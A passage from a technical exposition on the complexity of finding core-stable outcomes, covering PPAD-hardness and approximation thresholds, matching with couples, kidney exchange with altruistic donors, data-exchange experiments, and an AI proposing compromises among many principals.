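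Csáji proved the three PPAD-completeness results. Biró and colleagues proved the result for subtree hypergraphs, which holds even if the roads form a star, only one town can join more than one cluster, and no cluster has more than four towns.

For subpath hypergraphs, the same authors have an algorithm that is fast if all coalitions are small. It moves along the line and stores only which coalitions the most recent towns have joined and the worst coalition each of them plans to accept. If coalitions have at most three towns, and each town appears in at most ten possible coalitions and joins at most two, the algorithm stores at most 30³ = 27,000 cases at each step. With coalitions of ten towns, the bound rises to 30¹⁰, about 6 × 10¹⁴.

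With one coalition per player, the problem becomes hard somewhere between network hypergraphs and unimodular hypergraphs. Seymour proved that every unimodular matrix can be built from network matrices, their transposes and a single exceptional matrix. Csáji asks whether the problem is easy for the transposes. In the picture of one-way streets, the players in these games are travellers with fixed routes, and each street has one coalition, made up of everyone who uses it. If these games are easy too, the hardness of unimodular hypergraphs must come from how these matrices are combined.

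## Which approximations are tractable?

A committee or a group of hospitals may not need an exact core point. They might accept an outcome that meets every condition only approximately, or one that a few coalitions still have reason to leave. They might also be able to adjust the resources slightly, or to ignore coalitions that would gain very little by leaving. Some of these concessions make the search easy, while others leave it just as hard.

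### Every condition within ε

Kintali and colleagues define an ε-equilibrium of a preference game by three conditions on each player i:

- The weights that i assigns add up to exactly 1.
- The weight that i puts on another player j exceeds the weight that j puts on itself by at most ε.
- For every player j, either i puts at least 1 − ε on players it likes at least as much as j, or the weight i puts on j is within ε of the weight j puts on itself.

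In the circle of three players who each prefer to copy the next, the only exact equilibrium has each player keep 1/2. With ε = 0.2, each player may also keep 0.4 and put 0.6 on the next player, which is 0.2 more than the 0.4 that the next player keeps.

For matchings, Ishizuka and Kamiyama relax only the stability condition. The weights at each vertex must still add up to at most 1, but every hyperedge must now contain a vertex with a total weight of at least 1 − ε, instead of 1, on hyperedges it ranks at least as high. Such a matching is called ε-stable, or sometimes (1 − ε)-stable. For the three players who want to pair up, a weight of 0.45 on each pair is 0.1-stable.

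Finding an ε-equilibrium of a preference game is PPAD-hard if ε shrinks like an inverse polynomial, such as 1/n² for an input of size n. Kintali and colleagues' proof for exact equilibria used a cube with 2ⁿ steps along each side, so a player's value had to be accurate to n binary digits. Their proof for approximate equilibria starts from a grid with n dimensions and only eight steps along each side, so a rough value for each coordinate is enough. However, errors build up in the logic gates, because an OR of two slightly wrong inputs can be about twice as wrong. After each gate, a LESS gadget therefore compares the output with 1/2 and pushes it back towards 0 or 1.

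This rules out a *fully polynomial approximation scheme* unless PPAD lies in FP. Such a scheme would accept any ε and run in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε. For ε = 1/n², 1/ε is n², so the scheme would solve a PPAD-hard problem in polynomial time. According to Kintali and colleagues, their later reductions preserve this notion of error, so the same conclusion holds for their other stability problems. But the result does not exclude an algorithm that takes, say, n^(1/ε) steps, which is polynomial for any fixed ε but already n¹⁰ for ε = 0.1.

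### Hardness at a constant error

To also exclude this kind of algorithm, one has to prove hardness for a constant ε that does not depend on the input size. The standard tool is the *generalized circuit*, a network of gates that add, subtract, halve, compare and combine values between 0 and 1. The gates may form loops, so one cannot just evaluate them in order. A solution assigns a value to every variable so that each gate's output is correct to within ε.

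Rubinstein proved that this is PPAD-hard for some constant ε, but the proof did not give a value for ε, and any value extracted from it would be extremely small. Deligkas and colleagues observe that this did not rule out a fast algorithm with an error of 0.001, which would satisfy most users. They introduced Pure-Circuit to close this gap. Its gates ignore all values except 0 and 1, so a reduction from Pure-Circuit only has to keep those two values recognisable and can tolerate large errors elsewhere.

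Deligkas and colleagues' proof that Pure-Circuit is PPAD-complete starts from a colouring problem on a high-dimensional grid and feeds the colours back to a point's coordinates, much as the proof for core points does. Some coordinates may be undetermined, so the proof uses a tree of PURIFY gates to make many copies of the point. Since every PURIFY gate has at least one definite output, most copies consist entirely of 0s and 1s. The logic gates must also be robust. For example, an AND gate with one input of 0 must output 0 even if its other input is undetermined. Deligkas and colleagues show that weakening either kind of gate makes the problem solvable in polynomial time.

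A reduction from Pure-Circuit shows that solving generalized circuits to within an error of ε is PPAD-hard for every ε below 1/10. An error of 1/2 is trivial to achieve, because setting every variable to 1/2 satisfies every gate. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, showed that the exact threshold is 1/6. The problem is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for every constant ε at or above it.

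The hardness proof builds each Pure-Circuit gate from generalized gates and checks how much error it tolerates. The gate that negates x, for instance, subtracts x from 1 and tests whether x is smaller than the result. If x represents 0, it is at most ε. The constant 1 may be too small by ε and the subtraction may lose another ε, so the result is at least 1 − 3ε and exceeds x by at least 1 − 4ε. The comparison is reliable if this margin is larger than ε, which holds for every ε below 1/5. The PURIFY gate takes twelve generalized gates, and this construction limits the proof to errors below 1/6.

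The algorithm starts with every variable unresolved and uses the gates to infer information about their outputs step by step. It records what is known about each variable as one of seven states, and at the end it converts these states into the values 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 5/6. It fixes a comparison gate's output as soon as the gate's inputs force one, and Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos prove that later information can never force the opposite output. States can only become more informative, so the process soon stops.

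A larger ε needs a separate proof, because a solution for one ε may not be a solution for a larger one. For example, a NOT gate with input 0.18 and output 0.5 is satisfied at ε = 1/6, because the input is above ε, so it does not count as 0 and the output can take any value. At ε = 0.2 the same input counts as 0, so the output would have to be at least 0.8.

### A fast algorithm for preference games

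The same idea gives a simple method for preference games in which no player is indifferent between two others. In an exact equilibrium, a player keeps whatever remains of its weight of 1 after it has copied all it can from the players it likes better than itself. If each player likes at most two others better than itself, the method of Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos works as follows:

1. Give value 1 to every player who likes nobody better than itself.
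2. Give value 0 to every player who likes someone with value 1 better than itself.
3. Give value 1 to every player for whom everyone it likes better has value 0.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, then give every remaining player the value 2/5.

The values 0 and 1 are exactly correct for the players that have them. Each remaining player likes one or two other remaining players better than itself, so its correct value would be 1 − 2/5 = 3/5 or 1 − 4/5 = 1/5, both of which are 1/5 away from its assigned value of 2/5. Each player can then spread the rest of its weight over its favourites in order, and the result is a 1/5-equilibrium. If players may prefer any number of others to themselves, using 1/3 instead of 2/5 gives an error of at most 1/3. The obvious method of giving the unresolved players 1/2 from the start has an error of 1/2.

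The games that Kintali and colleagues use to prove hardness obey the limit of two, so they are hard for very small errors and easy at 1/5. Building Pure-Circuit from the gadgets in these games shows that they are also hard for some constant error in between. The OR and NOT gadgets, followed by a comparison with 1/2, give a NOR gate. Comparing a value with 1/4 and then with 1/2 gives the two outputs of a PURIFY gate, because the value cannot lie in both zones of uncertainty at once. Each gate takes a fixed number of players, and each value in Pure-Circuit needs to feed only one gate, so a sufficiently small constant ε is enough because there are no long chains of copies in which errors could accumulate.

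This hardness extends to fractional matchings. In the translation from preference games, suppose each player has a limited number of admirers. If a player could move more than a few ε of its weight to someone it prefers, some hyperedge without that player has a weight of more than ε. Adding the player to this hyperedge gives a larger one that no vertex fills to 1 − ε, so the matching is not ε-stable. The error in the game is therefore at most a constant times the error in the matching.

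| Problem | Polynomial time | PPAD-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized circuits | ε of 1/6 or more | every constant ε below 1/6 |
| Preference games, at most two players liked better than oneself | ε of 1/5 or more | some small constant ε |
| Preference games, no such limit | ε of 1/3 or more | some small constant ε |
| Fractional matchings, degree at most D | ε of 1 − 1/D or more | some small constant ε, if D is large enough |

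The bound for matchings in the middle column is trivial because giving every hyperedge the weight 1/D achieves it. With degree three, the error is 2/3, which leaves very little stability.

### When a few conditions may fail

Another way to relax a problem is to let a small fraction of its conditions fail completely. This does not help for satisfiability, because by the theorem on probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs), it is NP-hard even to satisfy nearly all the conditions of a formula that has a perfect solution. The analogous *PCP-for-PPAD conjecture* of Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein states that, for some constants ε, δ > 0, it is PPAD-hard to satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates in a generalized circuit to within ε.

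A 2026 manuscript generated with an OpenAI model presents a proof of a quasilinear version of the conjecture, in which the size of the translated instance grows only slightly faster than in proportion to the original. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos cite the manuscript but still treat the conjecture as open. The conjecture does not specify how large δ can be, but Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give an upper limit. They show that, for any constant ε, the problem is solvable in polynomial time if more than 1/5 of the gates may fail. For Pure-Circuit, the limit is 1/8 if each value feeds exactly one gate.

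The bound of 1/8 comes from cutting the circuit into small pieces. If each value feeds exactly one gate, the gates have as many inputs as outputs in total. A PURIFY gate has one more output than inputs, and a two-input gate has one more input than outputs, so there are equally many of each, and at most half of all gates have two inputs. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos show that dropping a quarter of the two-input gates, plus a small extra share, breaks every large tangle of loops. The dropped gates therefore make up at most 1/8 of all gates, plus the small extra share. The algorithm then solves the remaining pieces one at a time by trying every combination of values, so only the dropped gates can fail.

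The method runs in polynomial time but is far from practical near the limit. If 13.5% of the gates may fail, the pieces can contain up to 400 gates and 800 values, so the bound on the number of combinations is 3⁸⁰⁰, or about 10³⁸¹. If half the gates may fail, pieces of 11 gates are enough, and the bound falls to about 3 × 10¹⁰.

These results carry over only partly to preference games. The gadgets for these games have a fixed size, so one dissatisfied player leaves only a few gates unsatisfied. Therefore, if it is hard to satisfy nearly all gates, it is also hard to satisfy nearly all players. But the values of 1/5 and 1/8 do not carry over, because they depend on how one counts the gates.

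### Adjusting the resources

Sometimes the available resources are flexible, and changing them can make a stable outcome possible. In the example of three players who want to pair up, no split is stable. If player 2 may have two partners, the pairs {1,2} and {2,3} can both form. Player 3 would rather be with player 1, but player 1 is already with their favourite, so nobody can block.

This works much more generally. We start from a stable fractional matching and round each hyperedge's weight to 0 or 1, keeping zero weights at 0. We then change each vertex's capacity to the number of hyperedges it receives. In the fractional matching, every hyperedge contains a vertex filled to capacity with hyperedges that the vertex likes at least as much. After rounding, that vertex is full under its new capacity and has no worse hyperedges, so the hyperedge cannot block. The remaining task is to round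 so that the capacities change very little.

Nguyen and Vohra achieved this for couples who apply together for hospital jobs, a market in which a stable matching may not exist. According to Csáji, they proved that a stable matching can always be obtained by changing each hospital's capacity by at most two places and increasing the total by at most four. *Near-Feasible Solutions to Complex Stable Matching Problems* (Csáji, 2025) extends the approach to hypergraphs, colleges that share quotas, and trading networks with several goods.

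The hard step is finding the stable fractional matching that the rounding starts from. This matching usually comes from Scarf's procedure, and finding one is PPAD-complete in general. Some problems have a faster method. In the stable fixtures problem, where people form pairs but each may want several partners, the fractional matching is easy to compute, so Csáji's method takes polynomial time.

In November 2026, Csáji proved that finding capacities within Nguyen and Vohra's limits, together with a stable matching for them, is PPAD-hard. So even a method for couples that avoids the fractional matching cannot be fast in general unless PPAD lies in FP. The problem remains PPAD-hard if each hospital's capacity may change by any other fixed number, such as 100 places, and even if every couple would accept at most two pairs of jobs. Without any limit on the changes in capacity, the problem would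 be trivial, because every couple could have its first choice.

### Extra donors in kidney exchange

The resource can also come from outside the market. In kidney exchange, several hospitals or countries pool patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor. A coalition of hospitals may withdraw if it can give every member more transplants by swapping among its own patients. Payments are illegal, so the programme cannot pay hospitals to stay. *Core-Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors* proposes using altruistic donors, who give a kidney without needing one for somebody else.

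Suppose three patients have donors who can all swap with one another, but only two at a time. A fractional solution that gives each of the three swaps weight 1/2 provides every patient with a full transplant. Surgeons can carry out only one swap, which leaves one patient without a kidney. An altruistic donor with a suitable kidney can provide the missing transplant, so that all three patients receive one, as in the fractional solution. A coalition that breaks away cannot use this donor, because the donor registered with the common programme and not with any hospital.

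In the paper, an outcome is in the *d-supplemented core* if it uses at most d such donors and no coalition of hospitals blocks it. In the worst case, d has to grow in proportion to the number of patients, whatever the limit on the length of a swap. If swaps involve only two pairs, d never needs to exceed the size of the largest set of odd rings of compatible pairs in which no pair is compatible with a pair from another ring. In a random model with a fixed number of patient groups, this bound grows only logarithmically with the size of the market, as does the number of donors needed for longer swaps of any fixed maximum length.

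In simulations using an instance generator calibrated to real data, 1,439 of 1,440 markets had a stable exchange with the largest possible number of transplants, without any extra donors. In the remaining market, adding two donors was enough. But programmes choose among exchanges by medical priorities, and a typical set of priorities led to an unstable exchange in as many as 35% of markets in some settings. Adding at most three donors produced a stable exchange in every such case without changing the priorities. For comparison, about 300 to 400 altruistic donors take part each year in the United States.

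The proofs of the logarithmic bounds use Scarf's lemma and rounding, so they do not provide a practical algorithm. The simulations instead used integer programming in a loop that searches for a blocking coalition, adds a constraint against it and solves again. This method handled large markets on ordinary hardware, but it is not guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

### Ignoring small gains or large coalitions

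Leaving a group takes effort, so a coalition might stay unless every member gains by at least some amount or factor. Requiring such a gain does not change the worst-case complexity for listed games. The hard games of Kintali and colleagues use utilities from 0 to 6 only to rank outcomes, so replacing 1, 2, 3 and so on with 1, 10, 100 and so on makes the gains larger without changing anyone's preferences.

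Suppose an algorithm finds an attainable outcome in which no coalition can multiply every member's utility by more than nine. Raising each player's utility to the lowest amount that any of their coalitions in the balanced collection offers gives an outcome that the players can still attain, in which every utility is 0 or a power of ten. A coalition that could still block would multiply every member's utility by at least ten, or lift it above 0, which the algorithm has ruled out, so the new outcome is an exact core point. The same argument works for any other factor if the gaps between the utilities are large enough. With the original whole numbers, allowing any tolerance below 1 leaves the problem as hard as allowing none.

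The ε-stable matchings in the table are less strict, because ε measures time rather than utility. At a core point, a player's worst coalition determines their utility, even if they spend only a hundredth of their time in it, whereas an ε-stable matching can ignore that hundredth.

Restricting the size of coalitions does not make the problem tractable either, since the listed games that are hard have no coalitions with more than four members. Song, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion for a more natural kind of game in *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges*. Organisations share parts of their datasets, and each one's utility is its payoff from the data it receives minus the cost of the data it gives. If payoffs are concave and costs convex, the game is balanced, because averaging the coalitions' exchanges leaves nobody worse off. Finding a core-stable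 exchange is still PPAD-hard, even if only coalitions up to some fixed size can break away.

The proof turns every vertex and every hyperedge of a matching problem into an organisation. Each vertex can give away about one dataset's worth of data in total, and it values the data from its favourite hyperedges most. A few intermediaries ensure that a hyperedge exchanges the same amount with each of its vertices, and this amount becomes the hyperedge's weight in the matching. The proof uses only breakaway coalitions that consist of one hyperedge, its three vertices and their intermediaries. On the positive side, for any chosen α, Scarf's procedure finds an exchange in which no coalition can raise every member's utility by more than α, though without a polynomial bound on the number of pivots.

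### Factors that do help

Constant-factor approximations are useful when utilities have more structure than a ranking. In committee selection, n voters fill k seats, and a voter's utility is the number of elected candidates they approve of. A coalition S may break away with a set T of candidates if T is no larger than the coalition's share of the seats, k|S|/n. For example, with 100 voters and ten seats, 30 voters can claim three.

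*Proportional approval voting* scores a committee by giving each voter 1 point for the first elected candidate they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. Peters and Skowron showed in 2020 that a committee with the highest score is within a factor of two of the core. In every coalition that could break away, some member would get at most twice as many approved candidates as now. The argument needs only that no single swap of candidates raises the score:

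1. Add a candidate to the committee, then remove one of the k + 1 members at random. A voter with u approved members loses 1/u points with probability u/(k + 1), so the removal costs at most n/(k + 1) points on average.
2. If adding the candidate had gained n/k points or more, some swap would therefore have raised the score. So every candidate outside the committee would add less than n/k.
3. Suppose T more than doubled the utility of everyone in S. A member with u approved candidates on the committee would then approve of at least u + 1 new ones in T, each worth 1/(u + 1) points to them. Together, the new candidates would add at least one point per member, or |S| points.
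4. But T has at most k|S|/n candidates, and each adds less than n/k, so they add less than |S| points in total.

The guarantee holds even without finding the highest-scoring committee. One can start with any committee and make swaps that each gain at least n/(2k²) points until no such swap remains. Each voter contributes at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k points to the score, so a committee with ten seats requires fewer than 600 swaps, regardless of the number of voters.

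If public spending can be divided freely, there is one shared budget, and no values are negative, then the plan that maximises the product of utilities is in the core, so no approximation factor is needed.

### Nearly stable is not the same as near a stable outcome

An outcome that is stable to within a small error may be far from every core point. Suppose an employer has one job, which is worth 10 to each of two candidates, Ann and Ben. Hiring Ann is worth 10 to the employer, and hiring Ben is worth 10.01. If the employer hires Ann, the employer and Ben can block, but the employer would gain only 0.01, so the outcome is stable if we ignore gains of that size. In every core point, however, the employer hires Ben full time, and Ann gets 0 instead of 10.

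The same thing can happen with errors in time. In a preference game, SUM and HALF gadgets can form a loop that adds 1/128 to a player's value and feeds the result back. The player's value is 1 in the only exact equilibrium, because the cap stops the increase only at 1. But if ε is 1/128, the value 0 also counts as an approximate equilibrium. Each further HALF gadget halves the step, so a game with k HALF gadgets can have a false equilibrium of this kind with an error of only 2⁻ᵏ.

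An approximate solution therefore leads reliably to an exact one only if its error is exponentially small. Ishizuka and Kamiyama prove that ε = 1/2^(20m⁴) is small enough for a matching problem with m hyperedges, which for ten hyperedges means accuracy to about 200,000 binary digits. For each hyperedge, they take the vertices that are full to within ε and require them to be exactly full. At this precision, the resulting linear program always has a solution, and any solution is an exactly stable matching.

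## How well does Scarf's procedure work in practice?

Scarf's procedure can need exponentially many pivots, but the examples that force this are artificial. In a 2025 NeurIPS paper on data exchange, Song and colleagues tested the procedure on games built from real road data. The same paper contains the PPAD-hardness proof described earlier, so it allows a direct comparison between theory and practice.

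### Trading training data

In their model, an exchange sets the fraction of organisation i's dataset that organisation j may use, for every pair i and j. Organisation j receives only gradients, the numbers used to adjust its machine-learning model, and never sees the records, so it cannot pass the data on. Several organisations can use the same data at once, so i could share everything with everybody. But sharing has drawbacks, such as a loss of privacy or of a competitive edge, which count against the payoff from the data received. A coalition can secure whatever its members can achieve by exchanging data among themselves.

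Song and colleagues assume that payoffs are concave, so extra data brings diminishing returns, and that costs are convex, so each further record costs at least as much to share as the one before. The first assumption is consistent with model accuracy, which often levels off as data accumulates, and the second holds when an organisation shares its cheapest records first.

By the averaging argument described earlier, these two assumptions make the game balanced, so a core-stable exchange always exists. Without concave payoffs, one may not exist. In one example, three organisations can use a partner's data only if they receive nearly all of it, and none would find it worthwhile to share that much with both of the others. If two trade, one gets a utility of 1/4 and the other 1/8. Their preferences form the same cycle as those of the three players who want to pair up, so the third can always tempt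 one of them away. If each shares with the next in a ring, one organisation ends up worse off than alone. If payoffs were proportional to the data received, each could share half its data with each of the others, and all three would get 3/16. In general, deciding whether a stable exchange exists is NP-hard.

With concave payoffs and convex costs, finding a core exchange remains PPAD-hard even if coalitions are limited in size. The limit does make it easy to check whether a proposed exchange is in the core, because there are only polynomially many coalitions to test. If coalitions can have any size, checking is coNP-complete, even with linear payoffs. To prove this, Song and colleagues add an organisation that gives all its data to everyone at no cost. The others can do slightly better by leaving together only if a given logical formula can be satisfied.

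### Delays on New York roads

In the experiment, each agent has a route through a New York street network with about 4,400 junctions and 9,600 road segments, and wants to estimate the average delay on each segment of its route. It starts with four to nine measurements per segment. The average of z independent measurements has variance σ²/z, where σ² is the variance of a single measurement. An agent's payoff is the total reduction in this variance along its route.

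Suppose σ² = 0.6 for some segment, and one agent has four measurements of it while a second has eight. The first agent's variance is 0.15. It falls to 0.075 with half of the second agent's measurements and to 0.05 with all of them. The first half of the data brings three quarters of the benefit, as concavity would suggest. Costs are proportional to the number of measurements shared.

Scarf's procedure needs a finite list of utility vectors, but each coalition can reach infinitely many. Song and colleagues allowed only coalitions of three and put a grid over each coalition's possible utilities. For each grid point, they solved a concave optimisation problem to see whether the three agents could reach it. The reachable points became columns of Scarf's matrices. They wanted to find an exchange in which no coalition of three could raise every member's utility by more than 0.1.

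They tried 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 27 agents, with 20 random instances of each size, on a laptop. The instances with 27 agents varied widely:

| 27 agents | Least expensive instance | Most expensive instance |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | 533 | 9,198 |
| Time to build the matrices | 151 seconds | 9,822 seconds |
| Time to pivot | 2 seconds | 118 seconds |

The procedure needed 238 pivots on average and never more than 1,434, although the largest instance has about 10⁷⁹ sets of 27 columns. The paper describes the growth in pivots as linear in the number of agents in its introduction, but as "seemingly quadratic" in its results section. No instance had more than 27 agents, so it is hard to tell how the number of pivots would grow in bigger markets.

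Most of the time went into writing out the coalitions, which took 83 times as long as pivoting in the largest instance. With 270 agents there would be 3.2 million coalitions of three, about 1,100 times as many as with 27. At the same speed per coalition, building the matrices would take about four months. Many computers could share this work because the optimisation problems are independent. Pivoting can't be divided in this way, since each pivot depends on the one before. Larger coalitions are a more serious obstacle. Among 27 agents there are 296,010 coalitions of six, and even with only ten utility levels per member, each coalition would have a million grid points to test. The Chicago bus study avoided writing out such a list by searching for one blocking coalition at a time.

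The tolerance of 0.1 is also generous for this problem. On average, a road segment contributes less than 0.1 to an agent's initial variance, so even gains as large as the whole uncertainty about a typical segment don't count. Costs are also low, at most 0.001 per measurement and recipient if the formula's extra cost factor for each agent is 1. If all agents share all their measurements, no payoff can rise further, so a coalition can gain only by saving costs. Giving one recipient all of one's measurements for one segment costs at most 0.009, so an agent must make at least 12 such transfers before it could save more than 0.1. In the smaller instances, sharing everything may therefore count as stable without any search.

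The short runs do not contradict the hardness theorem. The proof starts from a matching problem with an exponentially small error, far below 0.1, and uses payoffs that encode that problem. The experiment instead used random routes.

### Couples who want jobs together

Earlier tests used Scarf's procedure to assign medical residents to hospitals when some residents apply as couples. Biró and Fleiner (2010), in *Fractional solutions for NTU-games*, give an example with two hospitals in New York, Queens and Memorial, with one place each. Adam and Eve, a couple, want Adam to work at Memorial and Eve at Queens. Bill is single and prefers Queens to Memorial. Queens prefers Eve to Bill, and Memorial prefers Bill to Adam.

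No matching is stable. If the couple gets both jobs, Bill and Memorial would both prefer to be matched with each other. If Bill works at Memorial, he would rather take the free place at Queens. If he works at Queens, the couple can take the free place at Memorial and his place at Queens. The only fractional solution gives weight 1/2 to each of the three applications. Bill then divides his time equally between the two hospitals, while Adam and Eve each work half the time.

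Scarf's procedure needs little adjustment for markets that match residents, including couples, to hospitals. The matrix B has a row for each single resident, each couple and each hospital, and a column for each application. A hospital's entry in b is its number of places. If a couple applies for two places at the same hospital, the hospital's entry in that application's column of B is 2. When the weights the procedure finds are all whole numbers, they give a stable matching. The procedure can therefore serve as a heuristic, a method that often works but is not guaranteed to.

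Biró, Fleiner and Irving, in *Matching Couples with Scarf's Algorithm*, tested this on random markets with 500 residents, 50 programmes and 500 places. Each applicant listed six choices. For each number of couples, they generated 1,000 markets and counted how many each method solved:

| Couples | Roth–Peranson method | Best other heuristic | Scarf, whole solution | Scarf, only wholes and halves |
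|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 952 | 976 | 895 | 999 |
| 50 | 701 | 911 | 649 | 978 |
| 125 | 277 | 752 | 356 | 859 |
| 200 | 41 | 281 | 202 | 692 |
| 250 | 3 | 10 | 158 | 588 |

Roth and Peranson developed their method for the American matching programme. The next column shows the best result for each number of couples among several heuristics inspired by the Scottish programme. These heuristics did better than Scarf's procedure with up to 200 couples, but when everyone belonged to a couple they solved only 10 markets, against 158 for Scarf's procedure. Few medical markets consist entirely of couples, but in Hungary many future teachers apply for pairs of subjects, and a student who does so resembles a couple.

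Market size seems to matter less than the share of couples. In the 2010 test, the procedure found a whole solution in 387 of 1,000 markets with 100 applicants, half of them in couples. With 500 applicants and the same share of couples, it found one in 356.

Some of these markets had no stable matching, and the experimenters did not know how many. A later study, *The Hospitals / Residents Problem with Couples* (2013), used integer programming, which either finds a stable matching or proves that none exists. In its tests with 1,000 residents, half of them in couples, 832 of 1,000 random markets had a stable matching. If the earlier markets were similar, Scarf's procedure failed in more than half of those that had a stable matching.

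Scarf's procedure might do better with several attempts, because it first changes the entries of b slightly to avoid ties, and these changes affect the result. In a market with eight residents and eight hospitals, one choice of changes gave a solution with halves and another gave the only stable matching. Biró and Fleiner, in *Fractional solutions for capacitated NTU-games, with applications to stable matchings*, report that in stable marriage problems, small changes for the men and larger ones for the women always led to the men's best stable matching. In the large test, however, Biró, Fleiner and Irving made only one attempt per market. They also did not compare running times, because they had programmed the methods on different platforms.

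A fractional solution can still be useful. Weights of 1/2 could stand for half-time contracts, and the rounding methods described earlier can turn fractions into a stable matching if hospitals slightly change how many places they offer. If exactly one weight is fractional, it must belong to a couple who would get two half-time jobs at the same hospital. Leaving out that couple and removing one place from the hospital makes the rest of the matching stable.

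### Does random noise make hard games easy?

Other pivoting methods also do much better in practice than in the worst case. *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples, the simplex method for linear programs and the Lemke–Howson method for Nash equilibria, which is a close relative of Scarf's procedure. Both can take exponential time but usually finish quickly.

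In 2004, Spielman and Teng offered an explanation for why the simplex method is usually fast in practice. They took an arbitrary linear program, added a little random noise to its numbers, and proved that a version of the method then takes polynomial time on average. This approach, called *smoothed analysis*, lies between studying the worst case and averaging over purely random inputs. Real data contains some noise, so if slight noise makes hard inputs easy, real data will rarely be hard.

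Many researchers expected the same for Nash equilibria, but *Computing Nash Equilibria* concludes that Lemke–Howson does not run in polynomial time on noisy games unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time with the help of random choices. The reason is that an equilibrium of a slightly noisy game is also an approximate equilibrium of the original game, as *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) shows. Finding an equilibrium to within an error like 1/n is PPAD-hard for games with n actions per player, so a fast method for games with that little noise would solve every problem in PPAD that quickly.

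This left open whether more noise would help. In a game with completely random payoffs, the chance that some pair of single actions is an equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, and a computer can find such a pair by trying them all. Boodaghians and colleagues proved that noise of a constant size is still not enough. They start with a hard game and make two changes:

1. They replace each action with many copies. If players spread their choices over many copies, the noise largely averages out, but the original payoffs remain.
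2. They add a large random game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. With high probability, every equilibrium then spreads over many actions, so the players cannot settle on a few actions that the noise happens to favour.

An equilibrium of the noisy game then gives an approximate equilibrium of the hard one, so the noisy problem is PPAD-hard under randomised reductions. But the construction is far from practical, because it turns a hard game with b actions per player into one with b¹⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰ even when b = 2.

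A much simpler argument shows that finding core points in the listed form remains just as hard when small random noise is added to the utilities. The hard games of Kintali and colleagues use whole-number utilities only to rank coalitions. Noise of less than 1/2 changes none of these rankings, and a listed game is balanced whatever its utilities are. A core point of the noisy game therefore still yields a stable fractional matching for the original preferences.

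Adding noise to the utilities differs from randomizing who likes whom. The cryptographic constructions described earlier produce random instances that should be hard. Batziou and colleagues trace the first average-case hardness result for PPAD to Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen in 2015. That result assumed a secure form of obfuscation, which is a way to publish a program while hiding how it works. But in listed games built from such instances, the preferences would encode a cryptographic computation rather than anyone's tastes.

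The polynomial bound by Faenza and colleagues covers every instance of stable marriage, so it explains the fast runs without assuming random preferences. No such bound can hold for all data exchanges or all markets with couples unless PPAD lies in FP, so a proof that explains the experiments in those two settings would have to use some feature of the routes or applications that people actually choose.

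## What does the hardness imply for an AI asked to find a compromise among many principals?

Suppose an AI system acts for 50 organisations, its principals, which ask it to propose a policy that no group of them would leave. For each coalition S of principals, V(S) contains the utility vectors that S could secure by breaking away and adopting its own policy. The AI must find a core point, which is a utility vector in V(N) that no coalition blocks, and propose a policy that achieves it.

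The works discussed below contain theorems and experiments about related problems, but none studies an AI in exactly this position. The conclusions about such an AI, including the answers to the four questions after the numerical example, are therefore inferences.

### What the task takes for granted

The task assumes that someone has settled what a breakaway group can do. Take three principals and three policies, A, B and C, with utilities (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). The AI may also draw lots among the policies, and equal chances give everyone an expected utility of 1. The stability of this lottery depends on the powers of those who leave:

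- If any two principals can impose a policy on all three, players 1 and 2 block the lottery. They can choose A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, which gives them 1.8 and 1.1. Some pair can block every other lottery too, so the core is empty.
- If a pair gets only two-thirds of the utility of the policy it chooses, and a single principal one-third, the equal lottery is in the core. A pair could block it only with a policy worth more than 1.5 to both members, and no lottery achieves that.
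- If those who leave lose the AI and get nothing, every lottery is in the core.

The preferences are the same in all three cases, so an operator who controls what leavers take with them can make almost any policy stable by making exit unattractive enough.

The definition of V(S) also assumes that what a coalition can achieve does not depend on what the others do after it leaves. Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*. In their model, firms exchange training data but compete for the same customers. A coalition blocks an exchange only if its members gain even when the remaining firms share everything with one another. If all customers choose the most accurate firm, an exchange in the core always exists.

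If customers instead divide in proportion to accuracy, the core can be empty. Suppose each firm's accuracy equals the number of other firms whose data it receives. When three firms share everything, each has a third of the market. Two can leave, share only with each other, and take half the market each, because the third then receives no data and so has zero accuracy. By the formula of Tang and colleagues, 35 of 50 such firms could leave a full exchange and each gain 21%, and no other exchange offers a better guarantee against breakaways. The existence of a core point therefore depends on balancedness, which an AI's designers would have to prove for their own setting.

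Comparing utilities between principals is also difficult. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that an AI cannot infer the scale of a person's rewards from their behaviour, because doubling all the rewards leaves the person's best policy unchanged. Scarf's procedure avoids these comparisons, but it still needs each principal's ranking of everything that the coalitions they might join could do.

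### Core-stable learning

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their records. *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent's utility as a constant M minus the model's expected loss on that agent's data. A coalition S of the n agents blocks a model if another model's utilities, multiplied by |S|/n, are at least as high for every member of S and higher for at least one. To block a model, ten agents out of 50 would therefore need another that gives each of them at least five times as much utility, and at least one of them more than that.

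If utilities are concave in the model's parameters, as in linear and logistic regression, the model that maximises the product of utilities is in the core, for much the same reason as with a shared public budget. The training protocol, CoreFed, weights each agent's updates by 1/uᵢ and otherwise resembles ordinary federated averaging.

This game is balanced in Scarf's sense. If we multiply the weight of each coalition S in a balanced collection by |S|/n, the results add up to 1. The agents can therefore mix the coalitions' models in these proportions, and concavity ensures that the mixture is good enough for everyone. So a balanced game with exponentially many coalitions can still be easy to solve if the coalitions' powers follow a simple rule.

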